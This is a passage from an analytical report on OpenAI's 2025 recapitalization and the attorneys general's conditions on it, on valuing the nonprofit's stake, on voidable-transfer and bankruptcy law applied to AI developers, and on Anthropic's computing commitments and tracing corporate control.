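| Nonprofit's power over the business | Managed it through a wholly owned company | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors, can remove them, and must approve certain decisions |
| Duty of the people running the business | Mission before profit | Balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests | Mission only on safety and security; balancing on other matters |
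| What the attorneys general can supervise | The nonprofit's management of the whole business | The separate charity | The nonprofit's use of its remaining powers, and the agreed conditions |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right for the nonprofit |
| Profits above the investors' caps | Go to the nonprofit | None for the nonprofit | No caps; the nonprofit holds 26% of the shares and a warrant |

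Whether the result looks like a victory depends largely on the baseline. Press coverage mostly compared the result with the 2024 plan. Obsolete argues that this helped OpenAI, because the company could present the nonprofit's survival as a concession while ending the caps and the nonprofit's direct management. The existing structure is the better baseline for a charity regulator, because the nonprofit held those rights and the 2024 plan was only a proposal.

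OpenAI's position also changed between May and October 2025. In its May letter to Bonta, it promised that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the company's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have a right to approve major decisions. But the letter described those directors as balancing the mission against shareholders' interests in the ordinary way, with no exception for safety. The October conditions include that exception, which is the clearest improvement the public documents show from the last five months of talks.

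### What the California memorandum requires

The memorandum has 28 numbered paragraphs. The first 21 set out OpenAI's commitments, and paragraph 22 contains the attorney general's promise in return.

Under paragraph 2, the nonprofit controls the company for as long as it holds a special class of shares, called Class N, which only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up. The shares give that board the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove directors, but that power is not described as "sole". According to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If every share carries one vote and everyone votes, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their combined votes to remove a director against the nonprofit's wishes, which they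 could not reach without Microsoft. They would need a smaller share if the company issued new shares that diluted the nonprofit's 26%.

Paragraph 7 lists decisions that need the nonprofit's prior written approval:

- changing the company's mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- selling material assets, or agreeing to a "deemed liquidation event"
- issuing more Class N shares, or other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some acquisitions
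- changing the company's charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

Venture-capital contracts usually define a deemed liquidation event as a merger in which the existing owners lose their majority, or a sale or exclusive licence of nearly all the assets. The memorandum does not define the term. A non-exclusive licence of the model weights, like the one Microsoft took from Inflection, might fall outside both this term and "sale of material assets". Whether it did would depend on the "definitive documents" mentioned in paragraph 7, so a reviewer should ask for those before relying on the memorandum's summary.

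Paragraph 8 changes the directors' duties. Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law allows a company's charter to depart from the usual powers and duties of a board. Under this provision, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. A board deciding whether to delay a risky model could not weigh the lost revenue against the danger to the public.

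The rule's effect depends largely on which decisions count as safety and security issues. The memorandum includes everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role, but gives no general definition. OpenAI could describe a decision to move computing power from safety research to a new product as a budget matter. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other areas where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

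Paragraphs 9 to 11 set out the SSC's own powers. Its authority comes from a written resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024, and the contract giving it an approval right over the company must be "consistent with current practice". Not For Private Gain points out that the resolution is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how far the right extends. Under paragraph 11, the committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, so the company cannot override a halt by showing that the model passed the company's tests.

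The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The memorandum sets no such rule for other members and does not require the committee to have its own staff. Paragraph 13 partly makes up for the lack of a staff requirement by obliging the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the people, research and technology it reasonably needs. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

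Paragraph 18 requires members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company to be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. The office can therefore regularly ask about releases and near misses, but it has to know what to ask. Paragraph 17 adds a public report at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of public benefit corporations.

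Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that materially weakens the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general gets time to act but no veto, so he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. Paragraph 19 lists fewer actions than paragraph 7. A sale of material assets needs the nonprofit's approval, but paragraph 19 requires notice to the state only if the sale also amounts to a change of control. A sale of one model's weights might therefore need the nonprofit's approval but no notice to the state.

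Under paragraph 20, a notice that leaves out material facts does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21-day notice period. The attorney general can also hire experts and charge the reasonable cost to OpenAI, which removes a common reason for a public office to skip an independent valuation. But because the nonprofit pays, the money comes from charitable funds even when the company's commercial plans caused the review.

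Paragraphs 22 and 28 of the memorandum set the terms on which California relied on OpenAI's information. Paragraph 22 requires that OpenAI left out no material fact, that no material change makes the information out of date, and that the nonprofit's board approves the deal. The memorandum treats the deal's financial fairness to the nonprofit as something the attorney general relied on, and reports no valuation of his own. In paragraph 28, he says he knows of no facts that contradict OpenAI's representations, and he "reserves all rights and waives none".

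### How Delaware's conditions differ

Delaware's and California's conditions are largely the same, and Not For Private Gain's notes match most of Delaware's paragraphs to California's. The two documents differ mostly in form and emphasis. California's is an agreement that representatives of both sides signed. It names the Superior Court in San Francisco for disputes and can end only with both parties' written consent. Delaware's is a statement by Attorney General Jennings that she does not object, subject to conditions. California's opening paragraphs focus on jobs, taxes and OpenAI's headquarters, which have little to do with protecting a charity whose beneficiaries are all of humanity. Jennings named three aims: putting the safety mission first, keeping the nonprofit in control, and treating the nonprofit fairly in money and in access to technology.

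Some differences in wording between California's and Delaware's terms could matter in a dispute. On safety issues, California's text places the mission-only duty on the company's "Board", while the Delaware text quoted in Not For Private Gain places it on the "directors". Delaware's wording makes it slightly easier to argue that each director owes the duty personally. Both states also wanted the nonprofit's board to have, within a year, at least two members who did not sit on the company's board, including the SSC's chair. California specifies that at least one other must be a "current" nonprofit director, but the Delaware Department of Justice's description does not. Read strictly, California's version would require a sitting director to leave the company's board, whereas OpenAI could satisfy Delaware's by appointing someone new.

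Delaware's announcement also describes some conditions less precisely than California's memorandum. It mentions advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" but doesn't specify a number of days, though Not For Private Gain reads the 21-day rule as applying to both offices. It provides for the nonprofit's access to the company's research, models and employees but omits California's rule that the nonprofit's board settles disagreements. A lawyer enforcing these terms would work from the statement of no objection, because a press release can simplify them.

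### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

The main dispute is about what "control" means. OpenAI told Bonta in May that the recapitalization was neither a sale nor a conversion, because the nonprofit would keep control of the business. On that view, the charity was giving up nothing that needed special justification. OpenAI compared the arrangement to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser.

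In a letter to both attorneys general the same month, Not For Private Gain (2025) replied that choosing directors is a much weaker power than managing a company. It cited a Delaware Supreme Court passage describing shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form". It also argued that replacing directors who favoured profit would not solve the problem, because their replacements would also have to balance the mission against profit and might have to make the same choice. The 2019 structure avoided this because the company's operating agreement put the mission first.

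This argument is convincing for any decision in which directors still balance interests. The October conditions address it only for safety and security. The campaign had asked for the mission to come first in all decisions, so it got part of what it wanted, though the public record does not show whether its letter persuaded the attorneys general.

Enforcement is weak wherever the balancing duty remains. According to the same letter, no reported case had enforced a Delaware public benefit corporation's mission since the state created the form more than a decade earlier. The nonprofit owns enough shares to bring such a case, but its directors would mostly be suing themselves, because all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board when the deal closed. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, saw "a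 bazillion conflicts of interest" in the arrangement, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

The attorneys general responded to the overlap with annual training for directors who serve on both boards. The for-profit company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers teach these directors how to put the nonprofit first. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Obsolete, thought a better safeguard was the nonprofit directors' legal duty to the mission, which an attorney general can enforce. That safeguard works only if the attorney general learns what the directors decided and why. Not For Private Gain therefore urged both attorneys general to require the SSC to record its reasons for important decisions in writing when it makes them.

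Critics also doubted that enough directors were independent. Paragraph 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Obsolete cites watchdog groups' research on three directors, Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, who ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or could benefit from its success. OpenAI counted all three as independent. If the critics were right, only four of the company's eight directors at closing would have qualified, one short of a majority. A regulator could ask how large each business relationship is and decide for itself whether the director is independent, since a relationship alone does not prove that a director's judgment is compromised.

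The parties also disagreed about whether anyone had to put a price on the nonprofit's control. EyesOnOpenAI and the consumer group Public Citizen pointed to Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Public Citizen wanted OpenAI to pay an entirely separate nonprofit a premium for control. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both offices to reject a plan to give the existing nonprofit a $100 billion stake. OpenAI answered that a valuation based on a change of control made no sense when control was not changing. It dismissed Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit as a sham.

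OpenAI's answer is weaker than it looks because, even if the nonprofit kept control in some form, it gave up its claim to profits above the caps, which had value. Jennings had Moelis analyse the deal, but neither her announcement nor California's memorandum gives a figure for what the nonprofit gave up. Outsiders could not check the exchange because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps or how many shares the warrant could yield. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that, because the share price must rise tenfold to trigger the warrant, the nonprofit has a financial reason to favour rapid growth when its safety committee might need to slow the company down.

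OpenAI's strongest argument was that it needed the money. It told Bonta in a letter that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because the old structure did not offer ordinary shares, while Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion. Without more capital, it argued, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI first. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago quoted by Obsolete, replied that capping returns at 100 times the money invested hardly limits fundraising. The letter did not name the investors who had declined or show what terms they wanted. A reviewer with subpoena powers could have used investors' correspondence and term sheets to test the claim, and in particular to check whether new investors needed the caps removed for earlier investors as well.

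Bonta and Jennings defended the outcome mainly by citing the concessions they had obtained. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that these would keep charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and keep OpenAI in California. Jennings stressed the primacy of safety and the size of the resulting nonprofit. Legal experts had told Obsolete that OpenAI should have to prove that the new structure would serve the mission better than the 2019 one, but neither Jennings's announcement nor the California memorandum explains why it would.

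### What the non-objection leaves open

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the recapitalization on stated conditions, but no court approved it. Their decision was about how to use their own powers, and it does not establish that the price was fair, that the 2019 asset transfer was lawful, or that OpenAI's directors met their duties.

The decision also does not bind people who were not parties to it. Paragraph 23 of California's memorandum confines its terms to the parties, and paragraph 24 sends only disputes under the memorandum to the San Francisco court. Musk's federal lawsuit therefore continued. In March 2025, the judge had refused to block the conversion while the case was pending but had offered an early trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) quotes Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff, who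 said the day after the deal closed that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct". The non-objection neither proved nor disproved his claim.

California's reservation of rights has to be read together with paragraph 22, in which the attorney general agrees not to object to the recapitalization itself as long as the conditions hold. He would also struggle to challenge terms that he knew about and accepted. He can still act if OpenAI withheld a material fact, breaks a commitment or later misuses charitable assets. The office needs to keep a complete record of what OpenAI told it before October 2025, because without one it could not show that OpenAI had withheld a fact.

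## Testing the price and the solvency of what is left

The attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI's recapitalization go ahead without publishing what the nonprofit's old rights were worth, so outsiders have to work from the few figures OpenAI disclosed.

A low price makes the party giving up assets poorer, which matters to a charity or a shareholder even if the party can still pay every bill. Creditors usually don't object to the price unless the deal leaves their debtor unable to pay them. A reviewer therefore needs to know both whether the party got enough for its assets and whether it can still pay its debts.

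### What the OpenAI nonprofit's stake was worth

OpenAI's figure of about $130 billion is 26% of a valuation of about $500 billion. Fortune's figure of around $135 billion for Microsoft's 27% stake implies the same valuation. The $500 billion came from a sale of employees' shares in October 2025. Buyers in such a sale get small blocks of shares with no power over the company. Multiplying the price they paid per share by the total number of shares gives an estimate of the company's value, but nobody has offered to pay that amount for the whole company.

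By March 2026, OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion after it raised $122 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). The table shows what an undiluted 26% stake would be worth at different valuations.

| Valuation of OpenAI | Value of 26% |
|---|---|
| $300 billion (funding round of March 2025) | $78 billion |
| $500 billion (recapitalization, October 2025) | $130 billion |
| $852 billion (funding round of March 2026) | about $222 billion |
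| $5 trillion (ten times the October 2025 valuation) | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation's actual stake has probably shrunk. If the $852 billion includes the new money and the Foundation bought none of the new shares, that round alone cut its stake to about 22%, worth about $190 billion.

The last row shows roughly where the warrant starts to pay, if the number of shares stays the same. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. Pricing the warrant requires knowing how many shares it covers and what the Foundation must pay for them, and OpenAI has published neither. The $130 billion therefore excludes this part of the exchange, which could be worth very little or a great deal.

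The rise from $130 billion to $222 billion does not show that the nonprofit got a good deal, because reviewers normally judge fairness by what the parties knew, or could have found out, at the time of the exchange. The rights the nonprofit gave up have also changed in value. Higher expected profits make a claim on everything above the investors' caps more valuable, and the value of that claim can grow faster than that of an ordinary share. Later events are more useful as a reason to look at old documents. If OpenAI's internal forecasts in October 2025 already pointed to a much higher valuation, a reviewer could ask whether Moelis, Delaware's financial adviser, saw them.

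The price also includes contracts signed alongside the share exchange. According to Fortune, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. A reviewer who compared only the 26% and the 27% would miss whatever value these terms moved between the two companies.

### Pricing the capped profits

The nonprofit's old claim resembled a call option, which pays nothing until a price passes a set level and then pays the excess. The claim's value depended mostly on the chance of extreme success and on the total of the investors' caps, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

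The example of a hypothetical developer illustrates how much the caps matter. Suppose its lifetime profits, in today's money, will be $100 billion, $500 billion or $3 trillion, with the chances shown below. The probability-weighted average is $510 billion, close to OpenAI's valuation at the recapitalization. The last three columns show what a nonprofit would receive under different arrangements.

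| Lifetime profits | Chance | Everything above caps of $300 billion | Everything above caps of $2 trillion | A 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 60% | 0 | 0 | $26 billion |
| $500 billion | 30% | $200 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $3 trillion | 10% | $2.7 trillion | $1 trillion | $780 billion |
| Average | | $330 billion | $100 billion | about $133 billion |

A nonprofit that accepted 26% in exchange for its claim would break even if the caps totaled about $1.67 trillion. It would gain if they totaled $2 trillion, but give up well over half the expected value of its claim if they totaled $300 billion.

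Two reasonable arguments support accepting the stake even if the caps are low. One is that a 26% share pays something in every case, and a charity that wants to fund projects soon may prefer a smaller but more reliable sum. The other is OpenAI's argument that ordinary shares attract capital and make the company more valuable. In the low-cap example, however, average profits would have to rise from $510 billion to about $1.27 trillion for the 26% share to be worth as much as the old claim. A reviewer can ask the company to show why it expects a gain of that size.

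### Pricing control

Buyers usually pay more per share for control of a company than for a small stake. The dollar value of this premium depends on which shares a valuer applies it to. At a $500 billion valuation of OpenAI, a 20% premium would be $100 billion if applied to the whole company, but $26 billion if applied only to the nonprofit's 26% stake.

Neither figure fits the recapitalization well, because the nonprofit gave up only some of its powers. It can still appoint directors and halt a release, but it no longer manages the business or puts the mission first in every decision. A valuer would have to price only the powers it lost, and investors' contracts may provide the best evidence of their value. SoftBank, for example, disclosed in April 2025 that its planned investment of up to $40 billion could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. This term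 shows that at least one investor thought removing the nonprofit's rights was worth a lot, though it does not give an exact price for them.

Some of these powers may have no sensible market price. A commercial buyer would pay for control to increase its profits, but the nonprofit needs control partly so that it can forgo profit, for instance by delaying a dangerous model. A market valuation measures what the nonprofit could have sold its powers for. An attorney general must also ask whether the charity can still do its job without those powers, however much it is paid.

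### Musk's bid as a market check

A rival offer can test a price that insiders have agreed on. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board rejected the offer. The nonprofit's $130 billion stake is about a third larger, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's valuation rose sharply between the offer and the restructuring.

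Comparing shares of the company's value is fairer. The bid equalled about 62% of the $157 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI in October 2024, and about 32% of the $300 billion valuation of March 2025, both above the nonprofit's 26%. But Musk's group wanted everything the nonprofit had, including control, while the nonprofit kept part of its control in October 2025 and also received the warrant. The bid therefore does not show that 26% was too little, though it gives some support to the critics' view that control and the capped-profit claim had a substantial price.

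The bid has serious weaknesses as evidence. Musk owned a competing developer and was suing OpenAI, and his lawyers told the court that the group would withdraw its offer if OpenAI stayed a charity. He may have wanted to raise the price of the conversion or stop it. A reviewer would check whether the bidders had the money, whether they had seen OpenAI's accounts and whether they could legally have closed the deal. An offer that fails these checks is not a substitute for an independent valuation, though it can still be a reason to get one.

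### When creditors can challenge a low price

The law of voidable transfers protects a company's creditors, including people suing it for damages. It does not protect the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI's for-profit company, because the Foundation is a shareholder, not a creditor.

The main state law is the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act (UVTA), a model statute that California has adopted with some changes. Under section 10, the governing law is usually that of the state where the debtor has its chief executive office, so a developer run from San Francisco generally comes under California's version even if it is a Delaware corporation. Section 548 of the federal Bankruptcy Code sets similar tests in bankruptcy.

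Both laws let a court undo a transfer that the debtor made with actual intent to hinder its creditors. They also contain constructive tests, which do not depend on such a motive. A creditor must show that the debtor did not receive reasonably equivalent value, meaning about as much as it gave up, and that one of these conditions applied:

- The debtor was insolvent, or the transfer made it insolvent. Section 2 of the UVTA defines insolvency as debts greater than assets at a fair valuation.
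- The transfer left the debtor with unreasonably small assets or capital for its business.
- The debtor was taking on debts that it could not pay when they fell due. Section 548 requires that it intended or believed this, while under the UVTA it is enough that it reasonably should have believed it.

Courts use no fixed percentage to decide whether a debtor received reasonably equivalent value. In *In re R.M.L.* (1996), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, looked at the market value of what the debtor received, whether the parties dealt at arm's length, and whether the recipient acted in good faith. Sister companies do not bargain at arm's length, so an independent valuation matters more in a sale between them.

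The insolvency test in section 5 of the UVTA protects only creditors whose claims arose before the transfer. Someone injured by a model a year later would have to rely on section 4's tests for capital or future debts. To assess capital, the Third Circuit asked in *Moody v. Security Pacific* (1992) whether the company's projections were reasonable and left some margin for error. Frontier developers often depend on rapid growth, so this test can be harder for them than a comparison of assets and debts.

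The deadlines also differ. Section 548 covers transfers made within two years before the bankruptcy filing. Under the UVTA, creditors generally have four years from the transfer to bring a constructive claim. Section 544(b) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankruptcy trustee, who collects property for the creditors, use the state law too. If a company made a transfer on 1 March 2027, section 548 would apply only if the company entered bankruptcy by 1 March 2029, but a creditor could sue under state law until 1 March 2031.

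### A hypothetical transfer of model rights

Suppose a developer has $40 billion in assets, of which $25 billion is model rights, and $12 billion in ordinary debts. It also faces a $60 billion lawsuit that it has a 20% chance of losing. It sells the model rights to a sister company for $5 billion in cash.

The lawsuit counts as a debt even though the developer disputes it, because Section 1 of the UVTA includes contingent and disputed claims. In *In re Xonics Photochemical* (1988), the Seventh Circuit said that a contingent liability should be multiplied by the chance that it becomes real. Here that is 20% of $60 billion, or $12 billion.

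Before the transfer, the developer has $40 billion in assets and $24 billion in debts, so it is solvent by $16 billion. Afterwards it has $20 billion in assets ($5 billion in cash and $15 billion in other assets) and the same debts, which leaves it insolvent by $4 billion. The price is a fifth of what the rights are worth, so an existing creditor has a strong constructive claim.

The estimated chance of losing the lawsuit decides the result.

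| Chance of losing | Claim counted as | Net assets before | Net assets after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| 10% | $6 billion | $22 billion | $2 billion |
| 13.3% | $8 billion | $20 billion | 0 |
| 20% | $12 billion | $16 billion | −$4 billion |
| 50% | $30 billion | −$2 billion | −$22 billion |

The answer changes when the claim's chance of success crosses 13.3%. Lawyers on each side could honestly disagree about whether a novel claim has a 10% or a 20% chance, and both would need to judge it from what people knew on the transfer date. Internal assessments written before the dispute over the transfer began are likely to be more reliable than experts' later estimates.

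In this test, the value of the model rights affects only whether $5 billion was a fair price. It does not affect solvency, because the developer no longer has the rights and is left with $20 billion whether they were worth $25 billion or $50 billion. If the sister company had paid $9 billion, the developer would have been exactly at the limit of solvency, but the price would still have been low.

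Being solvent on average also protects creditors less than it seems to. If the developer lost the lawsuit, it would owe $72 billion. It could pay about 56 cents on the dollar with all its original assets but only about 28 cents after the transfer, even if the chance of losing was 10% and the company passed the balance-sheet test. The tests for capital and future debts can address this gap because they examine whether the remaining business could cope with losses its managers should have expected.

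The direction of the transfer also matters. If the developer had moved the rights into its own wholly owned subsidiary, its shares in that subsidiary would normally have gained about as much value as the developer gave up. The developer's creditors could still lose if the subsidiary had its own debts, because the subsidiary would have to pay those first.

Section 546(e) of the Bankruptcy Code protects some transfers that fail a constructive test. A trustee generally cannot undo a settlement payment, or a transfer connected with a securities contract, if it was made by, to or for the benefit of a bank, broker or similar institution. The protection does not cover transfers made with actual intent to hinder creditors. In *Merit Management v. FTI Consulting* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a payment does not qualify merely because it passed through a bank between two other parties. A year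 later, in the *Tribune* litigation, the Second Circuit treated a company as a financial institution because a bank had acted as its agent in a share buyout.

A cash sale of model weights to an affiliate would normally fall outside the section 546(e) safe harbour, because it involves no securities. A developer that bought back $20 billion of its own shares through a bank might have a defence, even though its creditors lost the same amount. If an affiliate pays for model rights in shares, lawyers could dispute whether the safe harbour covers the exchange, so a reviewer should record how each party paid.

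### Counting Anthropic's computing commitments

The hardest part of testing a frontier developer's solvency may be accounting for its computing contracts. Press reports gave very different totals for Anthropic's commitments because they counted different contracts.

Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported more than $475 billion in agreements for computing capacity, or more than $750 billion including chip leases. The list of deals in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) explains the difference. Six contracts, with SpaceXAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda, add up to $475.8 billion. Leases of Broadcom equipment add $161.2 billion, AMD hardware adds at least $20 billion, and Google-designed chips due between 2028 and 2031 add an estimated $125–150 billion. The total is $782–807 billion, which was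 reported as "about $800 billion".

An earlier figure of $518 billion came from a confidential draft of the prospectus. The amounts in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report published by CNA, show that the figure included the Broadcom leases and AMD but not Nscale, Lambda or the estimated later purchases. It also included smaller amounts for Microsoft and xAI.

| Reported total | Document | What it includes |
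|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported on 29 September 2026 | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Broadcom and AMD |
| $475 billion | Prospectus of 26 October | Six contracts for computing capacity |
| About $800 billion | Prospectus of 26 October | Those six, Broadcom, AMD and estimated later purchases |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
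| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same total, updated |

Anthropic left its own total blank in October. Its later figures are higher than the press tallies, even though they exclude another $150–175 billion in possible payments whose amounts are not fixed, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). The first prospectus did not describe every deal, and some commitments grew within days. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reported that the Google commitment rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. For most purposes, $900.9 billion is the best figure before the listing, but a solvency test should not use it as the amount of debt.

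Because Anthropic receives computing in return for its money, a valuer would count only what the company would still owe for computing it could not use, minus anything it could recover by reselling the capacity. The valuer would also account for any right to cancel. The contract with SpaceXAI makes up $120.5 billion of the total, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice after initial periods that expire in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March, it would pay about $22 billion from December 2026 to June 2027, at the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month. Under the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic owes a minimum regardless of use.

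Timing matters most for the tests of capital and future debts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that at the end of September 2026 the company held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and had $6.2 billion of debt. It could therefore have paid the first year's commitments without new revenue or the money it raised in its listing.

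Meeting the commitments in the following years depends on growth. The remaining $381 billion due by the end of 2030 averages about $117 billion a year, while revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. That revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, so the commitments may prove affordable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of expected growth, EconoTimes reported. A creditor reviewing a future restructuring should ask for that scenario and rerun it without the assets the company wants to move, because a developer might not be able to pay for its computing without the revenue from its best model.

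### Special-purpose vehicles and lenders' contracts

Some of the borrowing that finances a developer's computers does not appear as the developer's debt. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), which retells a Fortune report, describes a $63 billion deal in which Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone finance a new special-purpose company. The company will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. It owes the lenders, and Anthropic owes it rent. A reviewer who looked only at Anthropic's $6.2 billion of debt would miss most of its exposure to this deal.

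Broadcom's guarantee reduces the lenders' risk. If Anthropic fails to meet its lease obligations and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must pay the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion to bring the total to $29 billion. The lenders would have to seek the other $11 billion elsewhere. Broadcom's maximum liability could reach about $43 billion.

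The guarantee moves much of the risk to the company that supplies the chips. According to UA.News, Anthropic can also cover eligible lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. This saves cash now but adds debt, normally at 9% interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School noted that such guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

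Lenders to the developer itself can write other protections into their contracts. A change-of-control clause may not be enough. xAI's lenders had one, and SpaceX still did not have to repay them after the two companies merged. Many loan contracts exempt deals that leave the same person in control, and Musk controlled both companies. Lenders worried about the new owner's other businesses need a clause that covers mergers between companies under common control, or a guarantee from the new parent. Without a guarantee, they can normally claim only against the subsidiary that borrowed the money.

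Limits on asset transfers are more directly useful when a developer moves model weights, though how useful depends on their exceptions. In 2016 the clothing retailer J.Crew used exceptions in its loan agreement to move trademark rights valued at $250 million to a subsidiary outside the lenders' control, then used those rights to support other borrowing. Many lenders have since demanded clauses that stop a borrower from moving important intellectual property this way. A lender to a frontier developer would want the clause to name the weights and code and to cover licences as well as sales, because an affiliate with a broad licence could run the same business without owning either.

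A lender can enforce such a clause without proving insolvency or a low price, and can do so before the money is gone. But contracts protect only the creditors who negotiated them. People harmed by a product rarely have a contract with its maker that restricts restructurings, so they must rely on voidable transfer and bankruptcy law.

### Johnson & Johnson's attempts to isolate its liabilities

Johnson & Johnson tried three times to use the bankruptcy of a subsidiary to resolve claims that its talc powder caused cancer. In October 2021, it used a Texas law to divide its consumer-health company in two. One new company kept the business, and the other, LTL Management, took the talc liabilities and filed for bankruptcy two days later, which paused the lawsuits.

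Johnson & Johnson and the new consumer company promised to pay LTL's talc costs up to the value of the consumer company, which the Third Circuit put at about $61.5 billion. The promise helped answer the objection that LTL had taken on huge debts and received too little in return. But in January 2023, in *In re LTL Management*, the court ordered LTL's bankruptcy case dismissed because a company with that much support was not in financial distress.

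LTL filed again in April 2023, about two hours after the first case ended. It had less financial support than before, and Johnson & Johnson no longer made the same promise. Lawyers for some claimants argued that giving up the earlier promise was a voidable transfer. The bankruptcy judge dismissed the second case in July 2023 because LTL was still not in enough financial distress, and the Third Circuit agreed in 2024. A different subsidiary, Red River Talc, filed the third case in Texas in September 2024, with a plan that Johnson & Johnson said most claimants supported. In March 2025 the judge in that case rejected the plan because the voting was flawed and because the plan would have released companies that were not bankrupt from claims. Johnson & Johnson then returned to fighting the lawsuits in the ordinary courts.

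A frontier developer might try something similar after an AI system caused widespread harm, by leaving the claims in one company and moving the model to another. If the company with the claims had enough money to pay them, a court following the LTL decision could dismiss its bankruptcy. If it didn't, the claimants could challenge the division as a voidable transfer, formerly called a fraudulent transfer. Section 18-217 of Delaware's LLC Act, which covers the division of limited liability companies, makes the resulting companies jointly liable if a court finds that the allocation of assets and debts was a fraudulent transfer.

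Claimants could still face years of delay, and the result may depend on where the company files. The Fourth Circuit, which covers North Carolina, makes it harder to dismiss a bankruptcy for lack of good faith. Georgia-Pacific put its subsidiary Bestwall into bankruptcy there in 2017 to deal with asbestos claims, and claimants repeatedly failed to have the case dismissed even though Georgia-Pacific had promised to fund Bestwall's liabilities.

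## Checking who controls the developer after a merger or listing

A restructuring can change who controls the developer even if the price is fair and there is enough money left to pay every creditor. Control is the power to choose a company's directors or decide its major actions. In a simple company, whoever owns most of the shares has that power, but frontier developers often separate ownership from control. For example, Amazon and Google each had Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, but both hold a class of share that normally has no votes.

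### How to trace control

A reviewer can trace control through the company's charter and the agreements that surround it:

1. List every class of share and its holders.
2. Record what each class votes on, and keep elections of directors separate from other votes.
3. Find out who can amend or cancel the class.
4. Find the event that would end its rights, such as a date, a sale or someone's departure.
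5. If a trust or another company holds the shares, repeat these steps for that holder until the chain reaches named people.

Share classes with the same letter can carry different rights at different developers. OpenAI's Class N shares let its nonprofit appoint directors, while Anthropic's Class N shares have no general voting rights.

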